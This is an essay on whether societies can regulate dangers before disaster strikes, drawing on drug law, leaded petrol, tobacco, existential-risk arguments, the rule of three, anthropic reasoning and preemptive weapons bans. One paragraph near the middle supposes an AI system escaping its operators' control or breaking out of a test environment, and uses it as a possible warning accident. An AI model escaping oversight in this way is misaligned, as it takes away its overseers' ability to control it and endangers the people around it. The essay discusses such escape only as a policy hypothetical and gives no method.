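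Doctors did not know at first whether the drug or the solvent was to blame. The American Medical Association's laboratory identified diethylene glycol, the solvent, as the poison. At the University of Chicago, the pharmacologist Eugene Geiling gave separate groups of rats the drug alone, the solvent alone, the shop-bought elixir, the flavourings, a harmless liquid and a freshly made mixture. Kelsey, in *Autobiographical Reflections*, remembers watching those rats as a graduate student. The rats in every group that received the solvent passed red urine, then stopped urinating and died. The company could have run the same test before selling the elixir. It could also have checked the medical journals, where several studies had already reported that diethylene glycol was toxic.

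Even so, selling the elixir was legal. The FDA could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA could not legally have seized it. Inspectors and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

The elixir may have moved Congress when dinitrophenol had not because it fits Birkland's definition so closely. The deaths came within two months, from one product with one cause, and newspapers and radio stations were warning the public while officials were still searching for bottles. Dinitrophenol had done its damage over a longer time. The elixir also arrived when a bill was ready and most of the arguments over it were settled. The disaster sped up the bill and, by Ballentine's account, also led Congress to add the section on new drugs, to prevent another such tragedy. That section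 turned out to matter most.

President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. It required the maker of any new drug to give the FDA evidence of its safety before selling it, including its chemistry, animal tests and clinical studies. Congress was responding to harm from one product containing diethylene glycol, but the requirement covered all new drugs, most of which didn't exist yet. The Act also moved the burden of proof to the company. Under the 1906 Act, the government had to find something wrong with a medicine that was already on sale.

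The new system had large gaps. It exempted drugs already on the market. If the FDA did not object within sixty days, even if only because it forgot, the company could start selling. When Kelsey joined the agency in 1960, it had seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drugs, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

### Thalidomide

That September, the company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill sold in Europe since about 1957. Kelsey's supervisors gave her the application because she was new and they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

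The animal tests of thalidomide looked good, but Kelsey objected to the clinical evidence, much of which she considered closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Her colleagues found gaps in the chemistry and in what was known about how the body absorbed the drug. Merrell hadn't shown that thalidomide was safe, and under the 1938 Act that was enough to keep it off the market, even though Kelsey didn't necessarily think it was unsafe.

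Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide. If the drug could damage an adult's nerves in a few months, she wondered what it might do to a fetus exposed for most of a pregnancy. During the war she had found that rabbit embryos couldn't break down quinine as their mothers could. Doctors had more recently learned that the antibiotic chloramphenicol was especially toxic to very small babies, and that hormones given to prevent miscarriage had partly masculinised some girls. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy. The company refused to do a longer study but offered to put a warning on the label.

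The argument was still going on when Merrell told the FDA on 30 November 1961 that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. By then the drug had harmed thousands of babies in western Europe. Kelsey recalls that the FDA found about seventeen cases in the United States, and that the mother had obtained the drug abroad in about half of them. The real number was probably higher, because the count left out miscarriages and some families kept quiet.

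The 1938 Act was in force before anyone sold thalidomide, so it was an anticipatory norm for that drug. For medicines as a category, it was a response to harm that had already killed more than 100 people. A rule made in response to an old danger can therefore protect a society against a new one.

Some of the American cases happened because the Act controlled the sale of drugs much more tightly than their testing. Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors and told some of them not to bother much about keeping records. The FDA believed for over a year that the number of doctors was thirty or forty. Many patients did not know they were taking an experimental drug.

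A reform bill had again been debated for five or six years before a scandal, this time over thalidomide, got it passed. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments became law in October 1962. With the regulations that followed, they required companies to send the FDA safety information before testing a drug on people, and doctors to obtain patients' consent. The FDA also had to approve a drug actively, so a drug could no longer reach the market because the agency had missed a deadline. And companies had to prove that their drugs worked. That last requirement had little to do with the birth defects, since the main complaint against thalidomide was not that it was ineffective as a sedative. The rules adopted after a disaster depend partly on which bill is already under discussion.

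Something similar happened with research on human subjects. In 1971 and 1972 Americans learned that researchers had deliberately infected mentally ill children with hepatitis at Willowbrook, in New York, and had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated in the Tuskegee study. AI Impacts traces the National Research Act of 1974 to these scandals. The act led to review boards for all research on people at federally funded institutions, whatever the disease or treatment.

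### Harm without a rule

Leaded petrol also had an early disaster. General Motors began promoting tetraethyl lead in the early 1920s as an additive that stopped engines from knocking. The compound poisoned workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. Four-fifths of those affected had convulsions and five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. Production stopped briefly, then resumed. By the 1970s and 1980s, virtually every country was adding lead to motor fuel.

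In April 1925, a month before a federal hearing on leaded petrol, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in a speech that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that the fuel would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognised the danger. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the speech, which *The New York Times* covered at the time. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first proposed a rule on leaded petrol on health grounds in February 1972, almost 47 years after the speech.

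The Bayway deaths were sudden and visible, so they served as a focusing event for the danger that the concentrated compound posed to factory workers. Small amounts of lead in exhaust fumes did greater harm, lowering children's intelligence and raising adults' blood pressure. The country had no focusing event for this harm, because its effects gave nobody an obvious reason to blame petrol.

Critics of leaded petrol also had to show that it was harmful, whereas after 1938 a company with a new drug had to show that the drug was safe. Showing harm was still hard in 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* describes how the official who drafted the EPA's proposal struggled to find scientists who would support it in public, and had few published studies to back up those who did. The agency went ahead by interpreting the Clean Air Act as not requiring irrefutable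 evidence of harm.

Manufacturers resisted the phase-out of leaded petrol to the end. Octel, which made the lead additive, ran newspaper advertisements in New Zealand and elsewhere under the heading "Unleaded petrol and cancer". The advertisements warned about benzene in the exhaust from high-octane unleaded fuel but left out the likely carcinogens in leaded petrol. In late 1994 New Zealand's energy minister began to waver over the phase-out, citing benzene. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* suggests that Octel's tactics may have contributed.

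The tobacco industry's methods are better documented, because researchers obtained its internal papers. Two American surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and strong evidence followed in 1950. In 1954 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies set up a Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* explains that Hill persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. They used some of the money to publicize scientists who doubted the link, so that the question would look open. The companies also offered voluntary codes on labelling and marketing. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company showed that the companies knew such codes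 were ineffective and promoted them to prevent mandatory rules.

Both methods depend on the kind of harm. Lung cancer takes decades to appear and also occurs in people who never smoked, so the case against cigarettes relied on statistics, which a determined company could dispute for years. Massengill could not do the same, because its customers died within about three weeks of falling ill and a laboratory could find the poison in the bottle.

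### When a rule carries over

A rule made for one technology protects people from a later one only if the new danger falls into a category the rule already covers. The 1938 Act applied to thalidomide because it was a new drug. Tetraethyl lead reached far more people than thalidomide, but the Act did not cover it because it was a fuel additive. Such boundaries can be arbitrary. In 1937, regulators could seize Elixir Sulfanilamide only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. They would have had no legal grounds to seize it if it had been labeled a "solution".

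The public may group technologies more loosely than the law does. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep among the events behind a sharp rise in European opposition to genetically modified organisms between 1996 and 1999, which was followed by national bans. British cattle caught mad cow disease from contaminated feed, which had nothing to do with genetic engineering. The list doesn't show how much either event contributed, but if the connection is real, a norm can spread to a related technology that shares hardly any of the original danger.

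The old test must also be able to detect the new danger. A standard animal test of the time looked for the dose that killed half the animals. It would easily have shown that diethylene glycol was poisonous, but thalidomide seemed safe in animals because they absorbed so little of it. In people, it damaged the fetus at doses that did the mother no harm. A reviewer who happened to know something about embryos held the drug up under a broader requirement, that it be shown to be safe for its intended use. A general requirement like this can cover dangers its drafters did not foresee. But it relies on someone thinking to ask the right question, and it gives officials a lot of power to delay useful products.

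Someone must also have authority over the danger when it matters. The FDA could keep thalidomide out of pharmacies but had little control over the samples doctors held. The EPA had existed for little more than a year when it made its 1972 proposal on petrol.

### What the record leaves out

Legislators don't always wait for a disaster. American states began passing laws on fully driverless cars in 2011, years before the public could buy one and seven years before a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. These laws probably owe a good deal to a century of experience with ordinary cars. Pearl (2020), in *Hands Off the Wheel*, calls them hastily conceived and both too broad and too narrow. She thinks insurance, convenience and consumer preference usually do more than law to determine how people adopt a new technology.

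Cases like this get less attention than the elixir because a danger that somebody stopped early leaves historians little to study, whereas a disaster leads to deaths, hearings and a statute they can trace back to it. Even Kelsey's fame depended on the harm to children in Europe. Without that harm, she might be remembered for keeping a popular sleeping pill off the market for more than a year, and some of the outside experts who worked with Merrell already thought the FDA obstructive. This bias makes disasters look more necessary for regulation than they are, though nobody knows by how much, because prevented accidents aren't systematically recorded.

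Kelsey mentions a Canadian case from about the time Massengill was preparing its elixir. A firm asked the government for permission to replace the alcohol in its vanilla extract with diethylene glycol, partly to avoid excise tax. Government pharmacologists replied that they knew nothing about the chemical's toxicity and wanted more information first. The firm withdrew its request after news of the elixir deaths arrived from the United States.

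## Why does learning from harm fail when the first case may be catastrophic?

Less than a year after Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, the United States had a law that would later keep thalidomide off the market. Learning of this kind depends on five conditions, which are easy to overlook because they usually hold:

- The harm repeats, so people can see a pattern.
- Each case is limited, so the lesson doesn't cost more than it is worth.
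- People can trace the harm to its cause.
- Enough people and institutions survive to respond.
- The practice can still change once they know about the harm.

Drink-driving met all five, although researchers did not properly trace the cause until the Grand Rapids study. Leaded petrol met them much less well, because its harm was hard to trace and nearly every country was using it by the time the evidence came in. So a society can fail to learn from harm even when there is no catastrophe.

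Suppose an engineered virus escapes from a laboratory and kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. The survivors would certainly respond, probably with very strict laws, and they might well trace the outbreak to its source. But they would have only one case to learn from, and they would learn from it too late to prevent those deaths. If the virus killed everyone, the other conditions would no longer matter, because nobody would be left to learn.

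### Bostrom on trial and error

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal. The bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

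Bostrom argues that people's intuitions about danger come from long experience with non-existential risks, such as poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics, Chernobyl and the two world wars. Events like these have happened many times, and people adjusted their attitudes by trial and error. Even the worst of them left humanity as a whole able to carry on. With an existential risk, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work. People would have to foresee new types of threat and accept moral and economic sacrifices in advance to prevent them.

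That much is close to a matter of logic. Bostrom's second point bears more directly on norms. He says we can't necessarily rely on the institutions, moral norms and social attitudes that grew out of managing other risks, and that we may find it hard to take existential risks seriously because we have never witnessed such a disaster. The last claim is about psychology and could be false, and he offers it only as a possibility.

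The argument shows that reacting to harm won't work, but not that foresight will. Bostrom himself points out that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it. He also notes that reducing an existential risk benefits everyone, whoever pays for it, so markets may invest too little in reducing such risks.

Foresight can also be mistaken about the danger. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it couldn't have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because a decision has to rest on what people know at the time. That seems right, but trial and error exposes false alarms as well as real dangers, so a society that gives it up will sometimes restrain a technology that was safe all along.

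### What is a clean record worth?

One natural reply to Bostrom is that people also learn from using a technology without accidents. If they have used it a hundred times and nothing has gone wrong, they seem to have learned that it is fairly safe. Simple probability is enough to calculate how much they have learned.

Let p be the chance of disaster on each use, and suppose that it is the same every time and that the uses are independent. The chance that n uses all pass safely is then

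(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback describe it as very accurate when n is large and trace it to work from the early 1980s, including Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

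Suppose the real risk of catastrophe is 1 in 200 per use, which would be appalling for anything that could kill millions of people.

| Safe uses so far | Upper bound on the risk per use | Chance of this record if the real risk is 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 per cent | 86 per cent |
| 100 | 3 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 600 | 0.5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | less than 1 in a million |

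A hundred safe uses are therefore more likely than not even with a risk this high. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the technology is perfectly safe and that it carries the 1-in-200 risk. After a hundred safe uses, they should put the chance that it is perfectly safe at only 62 per cent.

More uses would give better evidence, but it takes about 600 safe ones to bring the upper bound on the risk down to 1 in 200. If the risk really is 1 in 200 per use, a catastrophe is 95 per cent likely to happen within those 600 uses. This is a sad but ordinary way to learn the risk of a surgical complication, but testing a technology that could cause a global catastrophe this way means running the same risk the test is meant to measure.

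The rule of three gives a pessimistic bound on risk rather than a best guess. A hundred safe uses are compatible with a risk of 3 per cent, but also with a risk of zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such figures. The rule can also understate risk, because it assumes that every use is alike. If each new version of a technology is more powerful than the last, a hundred safe uses of the old versions may be poor evidence about the next one.

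The American space shuttle shows how far a clean record can mislead the people in charge. It had flown 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. Managers at NASA, the space agency, had thought that the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, it would take 300,000 safe flights to support that figure, and 24 flights could rule out only risks above roughly 12 per cent. A later NASA safety study, which collectSPACE, a space news site, reported, put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, the last of which was *Challenger*. If those figures are right, the chance of getting through the first 24 flights safely was only about 7 per cent. (Estimates made afterwards are uncertain too. Engineers at the time thought the risk was nearer 1 in 100, and an analysis soon after the accident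 agreed with them.)

Managers had more evidence than the number of safe flights, because on earlier flights hot gas had leaked past the seals in the booster rockets and eroded them. In an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the physicist Richard Feynman objected that people had treated the success of those flights as evidence of safety, when the damage was a sign that the design was not working as intended. He compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. Calculating the risks might also have helped. According to the NASA paper *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the agency estimated risks early in the Apollo programme, found them disturbingly high, and stopped the work to avoid alarming the public.

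Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the space shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. It fell substantially only after disasters, above all the losses of *Challenger* and *Columbia*, had revealed its main causes. Over thirty years the programme cut the risk almost tenfold. The programme did learn from harm, but nearly all the learning came from failures that killed a crew and left other people alive to redesign the vehicle. If a technology's first failure left nobody to redesign it, people would see the same 24 reassuring successes but get none of the later improvements.

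### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that a clean record is even weaker evidence than these calculations imply, because nobody can find in their own past a disaster that would have prevented them from existing. They call this hidden part of history the anthropic shadow and say it makes people underestimate the risk of extinction.

Their example is an enormous volcanic eruption. Imagine 200 planets with people on them, and suppose that over a million years each has a 50 per cent chance of such an eruption, which the inhabitants have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. About 100 planets have no eruption. The other 100 do, and people survive on 10 of them. Of the 110 planets that still have anyone to study the rocks, only 10 show signs of an eruption. The survivors would find a frequency of 1 in 11, when the real chance was 1 in 2, so the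 historical frequency is too low by a factor of 5.5. In general, if P is the chance of the event and Q the chance of surviving it, the frequency among survivors is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The deadlier a type of event is, the more the historical record understates how often it happens. If an event kills everyone, anyone alive to check the record will find no past cases, however common they are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people can't use the historical record to estimate how likely such an event is.

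Some people feared that particle colliders might set off a process that destroys the Earth. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees offered a reassuring argument. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, at higher energies than any collider could reach, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues reply that people would find the Earth intact whether such disasters were rare or common, because no one is left to observe a planet that has been destroyed.

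Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors do tend to find too few eruptions in their past, but their survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel out.

We can add 200 safer planets to the example, where the chance of an eruption is 5 per cent instead of 50. About 190 of them have no eruption, and people survive on one of the other ten. Someone who lives on one of these 400 planets doesn't know which kind it is, and finds no eruption in its past. People could make that observation on 290 planets, 100 dangerous and 190 safer, so she should think it about 66 per cent likely that hers is one of the safer ones. An astronomer watching from elsewhere, in no danger, would reach the same figure by comparing the chances of no eruption, 95 per cent and 50 per cent, so the inhabitant doesn't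 need to correct for her own survival.

The same holds for a longer history. Suppose there were k eruptions in n periods, and people survived all of them. The probability of that history is proportional to

pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

where p is the unknown chance of an eruption and q the known chance of surviving one. The last factor is the only place where survival comes in, and it doesn't contain p. It therefore has no effect on which values of p the history favours, and people can estimate p as they would estimate the bias of a coin from a series of tosses. According to Thomas, the factor of 5.5 answers a different question. It says what survivors will probably find if the true rate is known, when what they want is the true rate, given what they have found.

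Other critics reached similar conclusions earlier. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 essay, imagines someone who picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, then plays Russian roulette with it and survives. She now has good reason to think she picked the safer gun, even though she could not have observed her own death. One reader, Jonas Moss, at first disagreed, and the essay replies with a bet on a second round. A player who keeps the same gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who sees no reason to prefer it and switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023) argues that the two main theories of how to reason from one's own existence both reject the anthropic shadow. It disputes the claim that surviving the Cold War tells us nothing about how dangerous it was.

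The critics seem to have the stronger argument, although Thomas accepts that one of his assumptions, about when people should match their beliefs to known chances, will be controversial. If the critics are right, a clean record gives the people whose lives depended on it as much evidence of safety as it gives anyone else.

We may learn very little about the risk of a catastrophe from years without one. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If each of those 81 years counts as an independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3.7 per cent a year. At that rate, a nuclear war would be about 98 per cent likely within a century. The same record is consistent with a very small risk. A new technology has hardly any record at all. Ćirković and colleagues, who deal mainly with natural hazards, say that the distant past is generally little help with man-made ones,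 and Thomas says much the same about new kinds of catastrophe.

Thomas shows that people can draw sound conclusions from the absence of a disaster, but another problem remains, which is more about politics than probability. In the case of drink-driving, observed harm also supplied other things, such as bereaved parents and a traceable cause. No society will ever have those for a harm that leaves no survivors, however well it estimates the odds.

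### Collingridge's dilemma

The last of the five conditions, that the practice can still change, can fail even when the harm is slow and survivable. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology but don't know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or lead in petrol. Today everyone knows about these problems, but other technologies depend on the car, so changing it means changing them too.

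People are sometimes to blame for their ignorance about a technology, however. Henderson warned about leaded petrol in 1925, when stopping it would have been fairly cheap. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) describes what Collingridge called the Kehoe problem, in which a few experts dominate a field and their errors can last for a long time. Kehoe was the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, and his findings came to determine a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

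Collingridge thought attempts to predict a new technology's effects were hopeless, so he concentrated on keeping technologies easy to change. He called a decision "corrigible" if people could discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake would do little damage before they corrected it. He was wary of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. Genus and Stirling report that he also thought societies should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps.

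Croy's main objection is that this advice still depends on prediction. Corrigibility costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how bad the mistakes might be. In 1908 nobody could have worked out what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars. Croy also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could forecast the effects of cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* likewise finds that the severity of the dilemma varies, and that societies have tended to manage risks better when they understood how the harm would come about, even if the technology was new.

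Collingridge's dilemma and Bostrom's argument describe different problems, and either can occur without the other. Cars became hard to change without ever threatening to kill everyone at once. The first atomic bomb was the reverse case, since nothing in ordinary life depended on it yet and the physicists could have called off the test. Corrigibility is a good remedy for Collingridge's problem but does much less for Bostrom's, because it assumes that people can correct a mistake after making it. If a mistake might be fatal, Collingridge's own definition implies that the decision isn't corrigible, and his advice then comes close to a recommendation not to go ahead. Disputes over the precautionary principle are about how much evidence of danger would justify that recommendation.

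### When does the argument apply?

All of this assumes the catastrophe comes first. If smaller harms of the same kind come before it, people can learn from those, and trial and error may work.

Some dangers, such as asteroid impacts, come in many sizes, and scientists can use the sizes of known craters to help estimate the risk from large impacts. Other dangers have no small version. If an atomic explosion could have ignited the atmosphere, there would have been no smaller ignitions beforehand as a warning. Many technologies are harder to classify. Bostrom mentions Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. No people fell ill, but the accident showed that an engineered virus could be far deadlier than its makers intended.

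A lack of catastrophes may reflect either luck or effective precautions. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why toxic chemicals, nuclear power and other risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, despite several close calls. If precautions were the reason, people protected themselves without a full-scale disaster to learn from, and doing so is sometimes easier than Bostrom's argument suggests.

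People disagree about whether smaller AI accidents would come before a catastrophe, and some doubt that the catastrophe is worth planning for. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes critics who reject such scenarios as speculative and want governments to deal with present harms such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. Those harms can support rules of their own, but they count as smaller cases of the feared catastrophe only if they come about in the same way. A biased hiring program has little in common with a system that escapes its operators' control. An AI system that broke out of a test environment and did minor damage would be much closer. Anyone who says that a technology leaves no room for trial and error has to explain why an accident like that would not happen first, or why people would learn too little from it.

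## Have weapons been banned before they were used?

Governments have several times tried to ban a weapon before armies had used it much in battle. They banned explosive bullets in 1868, bombs dropped from balloons and shells filled with gas in 1899, and lasers designed to blind people in 1995. The bans on explosive bullets and blinding lasers have mostly held. The balloon ban lapsed as aircraft improved, and armies broke the gas ban in the First World War. None of these weapons could have destroyed humanity, so governments could have waited to learn from casualties. Because they didn't, weapons law is useful for studying what can persuade people to prohibit a harm they have hardly seen.

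### Explosive bullets

Infantry weapons began to improve quickly in the 1840s, after barely changing for a century. One new design was a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, which was useful for blowing up ammunition wagons. By 1867, a newer version also exploded in soft targets such as the human body, where the expanding gas and fragments of casing caused terrible wounds.

The Russian government offered to give up the bullet if other governments did too, and in 1868 it called a conference in St Petersburg. It may have been thinking of the Crimean War, in which Russia had suffered some 256,000 casualties. It may also have wanted to stop other armies from adopting the bullet on a large scale. A public campaign was unnecessary because governments and soldiers only had to convince one another.

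The resulting declaration had 19 parties, nearly all of them European. They agreed not to fire explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams at one another's troops, which still allowed most artillery shells. According to the preamble, the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and a weapon that needlessly aggravates the suffering of disabled men, or makes their death inevitable, goes beyond that aim. Lawyers now call this the principle of unnecessary suffering, and it has probably mattered more than the ban.

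Britain inserted the clause that limited the ban to wars between the parties. It had a small army and counted on technology to make up for that, and the clause left it free to use the bullets in its empire, where it fought many of its wars.

Thirty years later, British troops complained that their new rifle made small wounds that rarely killed at once, so the munitions works at Dum Dum, outside Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded on entering the body. In 1898 critics in Parliament suggested that the "dum-dum" broke the 1868 declaration. Ministers could reply that it didn't explode, but they had more trouble answering the charge that it violated the declaration's spirit. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the British delegate Sir John Ardagh argued that a wounded European soldier would stop fighting, whereas Britain's colonial opponents would keep advancing. The conference banned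 expanding bullets anyway. Some delegations were enthusiastic because they expected the ban to hurt mainly Britain. Britain accepted the ban by 1907 out of concern for its reputation.

British troops had used expanding bullets in colonial wars before the ban, so it was not an anticipatory norm. But its supporters arrived at it partly by extending a rule that was anticipatory.

### Balloons and gas

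The delegates at The Hague also agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons. Their main objection was that balloons were so inaccurate that the bombs might land on anyone. They limited the ban to five years because they expected a steerable airship would soon make accurate bombing possible, and they didn't want to rule it out in advance. France, Germany and Russia were among the states that ratified the ban. Britain refused, and one of its senior soldiers, Lord Wolseley, urged the army to look into dropping bombs from balloons.

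By 1907 the governments had changed sides. Britain now feared air power would threaten its naval supremacy and wanted to renew the ban, while France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and opposed it. Too few states ratified a renewal for it to have much effect, and the second Hague conference settled for a weaker rule, extending the existing ban on attacking undefended towns to attacks "by whatever means". An Italian airman dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in November 1911, over Libya. By the end of the First World War, all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

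Another declaration of 1899 banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Nobody had developed such shells yet. Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American admiral and delegate, objected that nobody could prove they would be inhumane or unnecessarily cruel. His objection was reasonable given the evidence in 1899, but it could have been made at any time before the first gas attack.

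Most of the other governments accepted the ban, presumably because they didn't think gas shells were essential. In April 1915 German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders, which arguably didn't break the declaration because cylinders are not projectiles. Both sides were soon using gas on a large scale, including in shells.

### Blinding lasers

The most successful case is the ban on blinding lasers, which Sweden first proposed in 1973 and proposed again with Switzerland at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. Most governments were unaware of the research and thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, draws heavily on those meetings.

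Blinding laser weapons were closer to use than most governments thought. American forces took two laser prototypes, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that American military lawyers had concluded it was lawful to blind soldiers deliberately. The US Army was also developing a hand-held device, the Laser Countermeasures System, that could burn out a person's retinas from up to 3,000 feet away.

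Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, describes how the United States abandoned its opposition to a ban within nine months. In January 1995 the American delegate told a preparatory meeting that the humanitarian benefit of a ban would not justify the difficulties it would cause for legitimate lasers. In May Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American laser programmes, many of them previously unknown to the public. In July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. On 1 September, after a summer of argument inside the Pentagon, Perry prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness.

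Governments adopted the ban on 13 October, according to Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). It became Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can attach separate agreements on particular weapons. The ICRC's *Ban on Blinding Laser Weapons to Become Binding International Law* (1998) reports that Hungary was the twentieth state to ratify the protocol, which brought it into force later in 1998.

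The ICRC had wanted one short sentence prohibiting blinding as a method of warfare, but the final text prohibits only the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", which means the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. Armies may still use lasers against optical equipment, even if someone is looking through it, and the protocol doesn't cover accidental blinding. American officials worried that a broader ban would expose soldiers to war crimes charges over accidents. Germany answered that soldiers were more likely to be blinded than prosecuted, but the United States and Britain prevailed.

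Blinding lasers may have been used before they were banned, although people often say otherwise, and China's delegate praised the protocol for banning them before use. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes an American soldier in the Gulf War who was looking through a rangefinder when a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded him. The ICRC considered him one of the first known victims of a blinding laser. If he was, a small amount of harm had been observed before the ban. The protocol might not have protected him, however, because he was looking through an optical instrument.

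Still, in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) calls the laser ban by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. She knew of no party that had broken it and no state that had used such lasers in armed conflict.

### What replaced the casualties

Opponents of blinding lasers had almost nobody who could describe actual harm, as bereaved parents could in the drink-driving debate, so they pointed to the victims of another weapon. In 1994 the ICRC published a pamphlet titled *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?*, and its campaign used photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. The political scientist Richard Price calls this technique "grafting". Campaigners pick out a feature that the new weapon shares with one people already condemn, and ask the public to extend the condemnation.

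The photographs were powerful, but they weren't evidence about lasers. Mustard gas injures mainly the surface of the eye, and many of the men it blinded recovered their sight, whereas a laser can permanently destroy the retina. The campaign's claims were credible because experts already understood how lasers damage eyes. Crootof thinks the ban succeeded partly because this understanding meant governments knew exactly what they were giving up. An analogy would be much riskier if the feature it relied on were in doubt.

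Campaigners also appealed to principles that governments had already accepted, including the principle of unnecessary suffering, which was by then more than a century old. They argued that blinding violated it because doctors couldn't cure the injury, it caused severe psychological damage, and no state still blinded people as a punishment, though many still executed them. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, adds that sight provides 80 to 90 per cent of a person's sensory stimulation.

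The Martens Clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague conference, leaves people in war under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. In June 1995 the European Parliament used nearly the same language about deliberate blinding. Such a clause can cover a weapon that its drafters never imagined, much as the 1938 medicines law covered thalidomide, but it does little to settle whether a particular weapon is legal. American military lawyers had applied another general principle, the test of unnecessary suffering, to blinding lasers and found them lawful. Sweden thought the lasers were already illegal but still wanted a protocol, because a general principle left too much room for doubt about a particular weapon.

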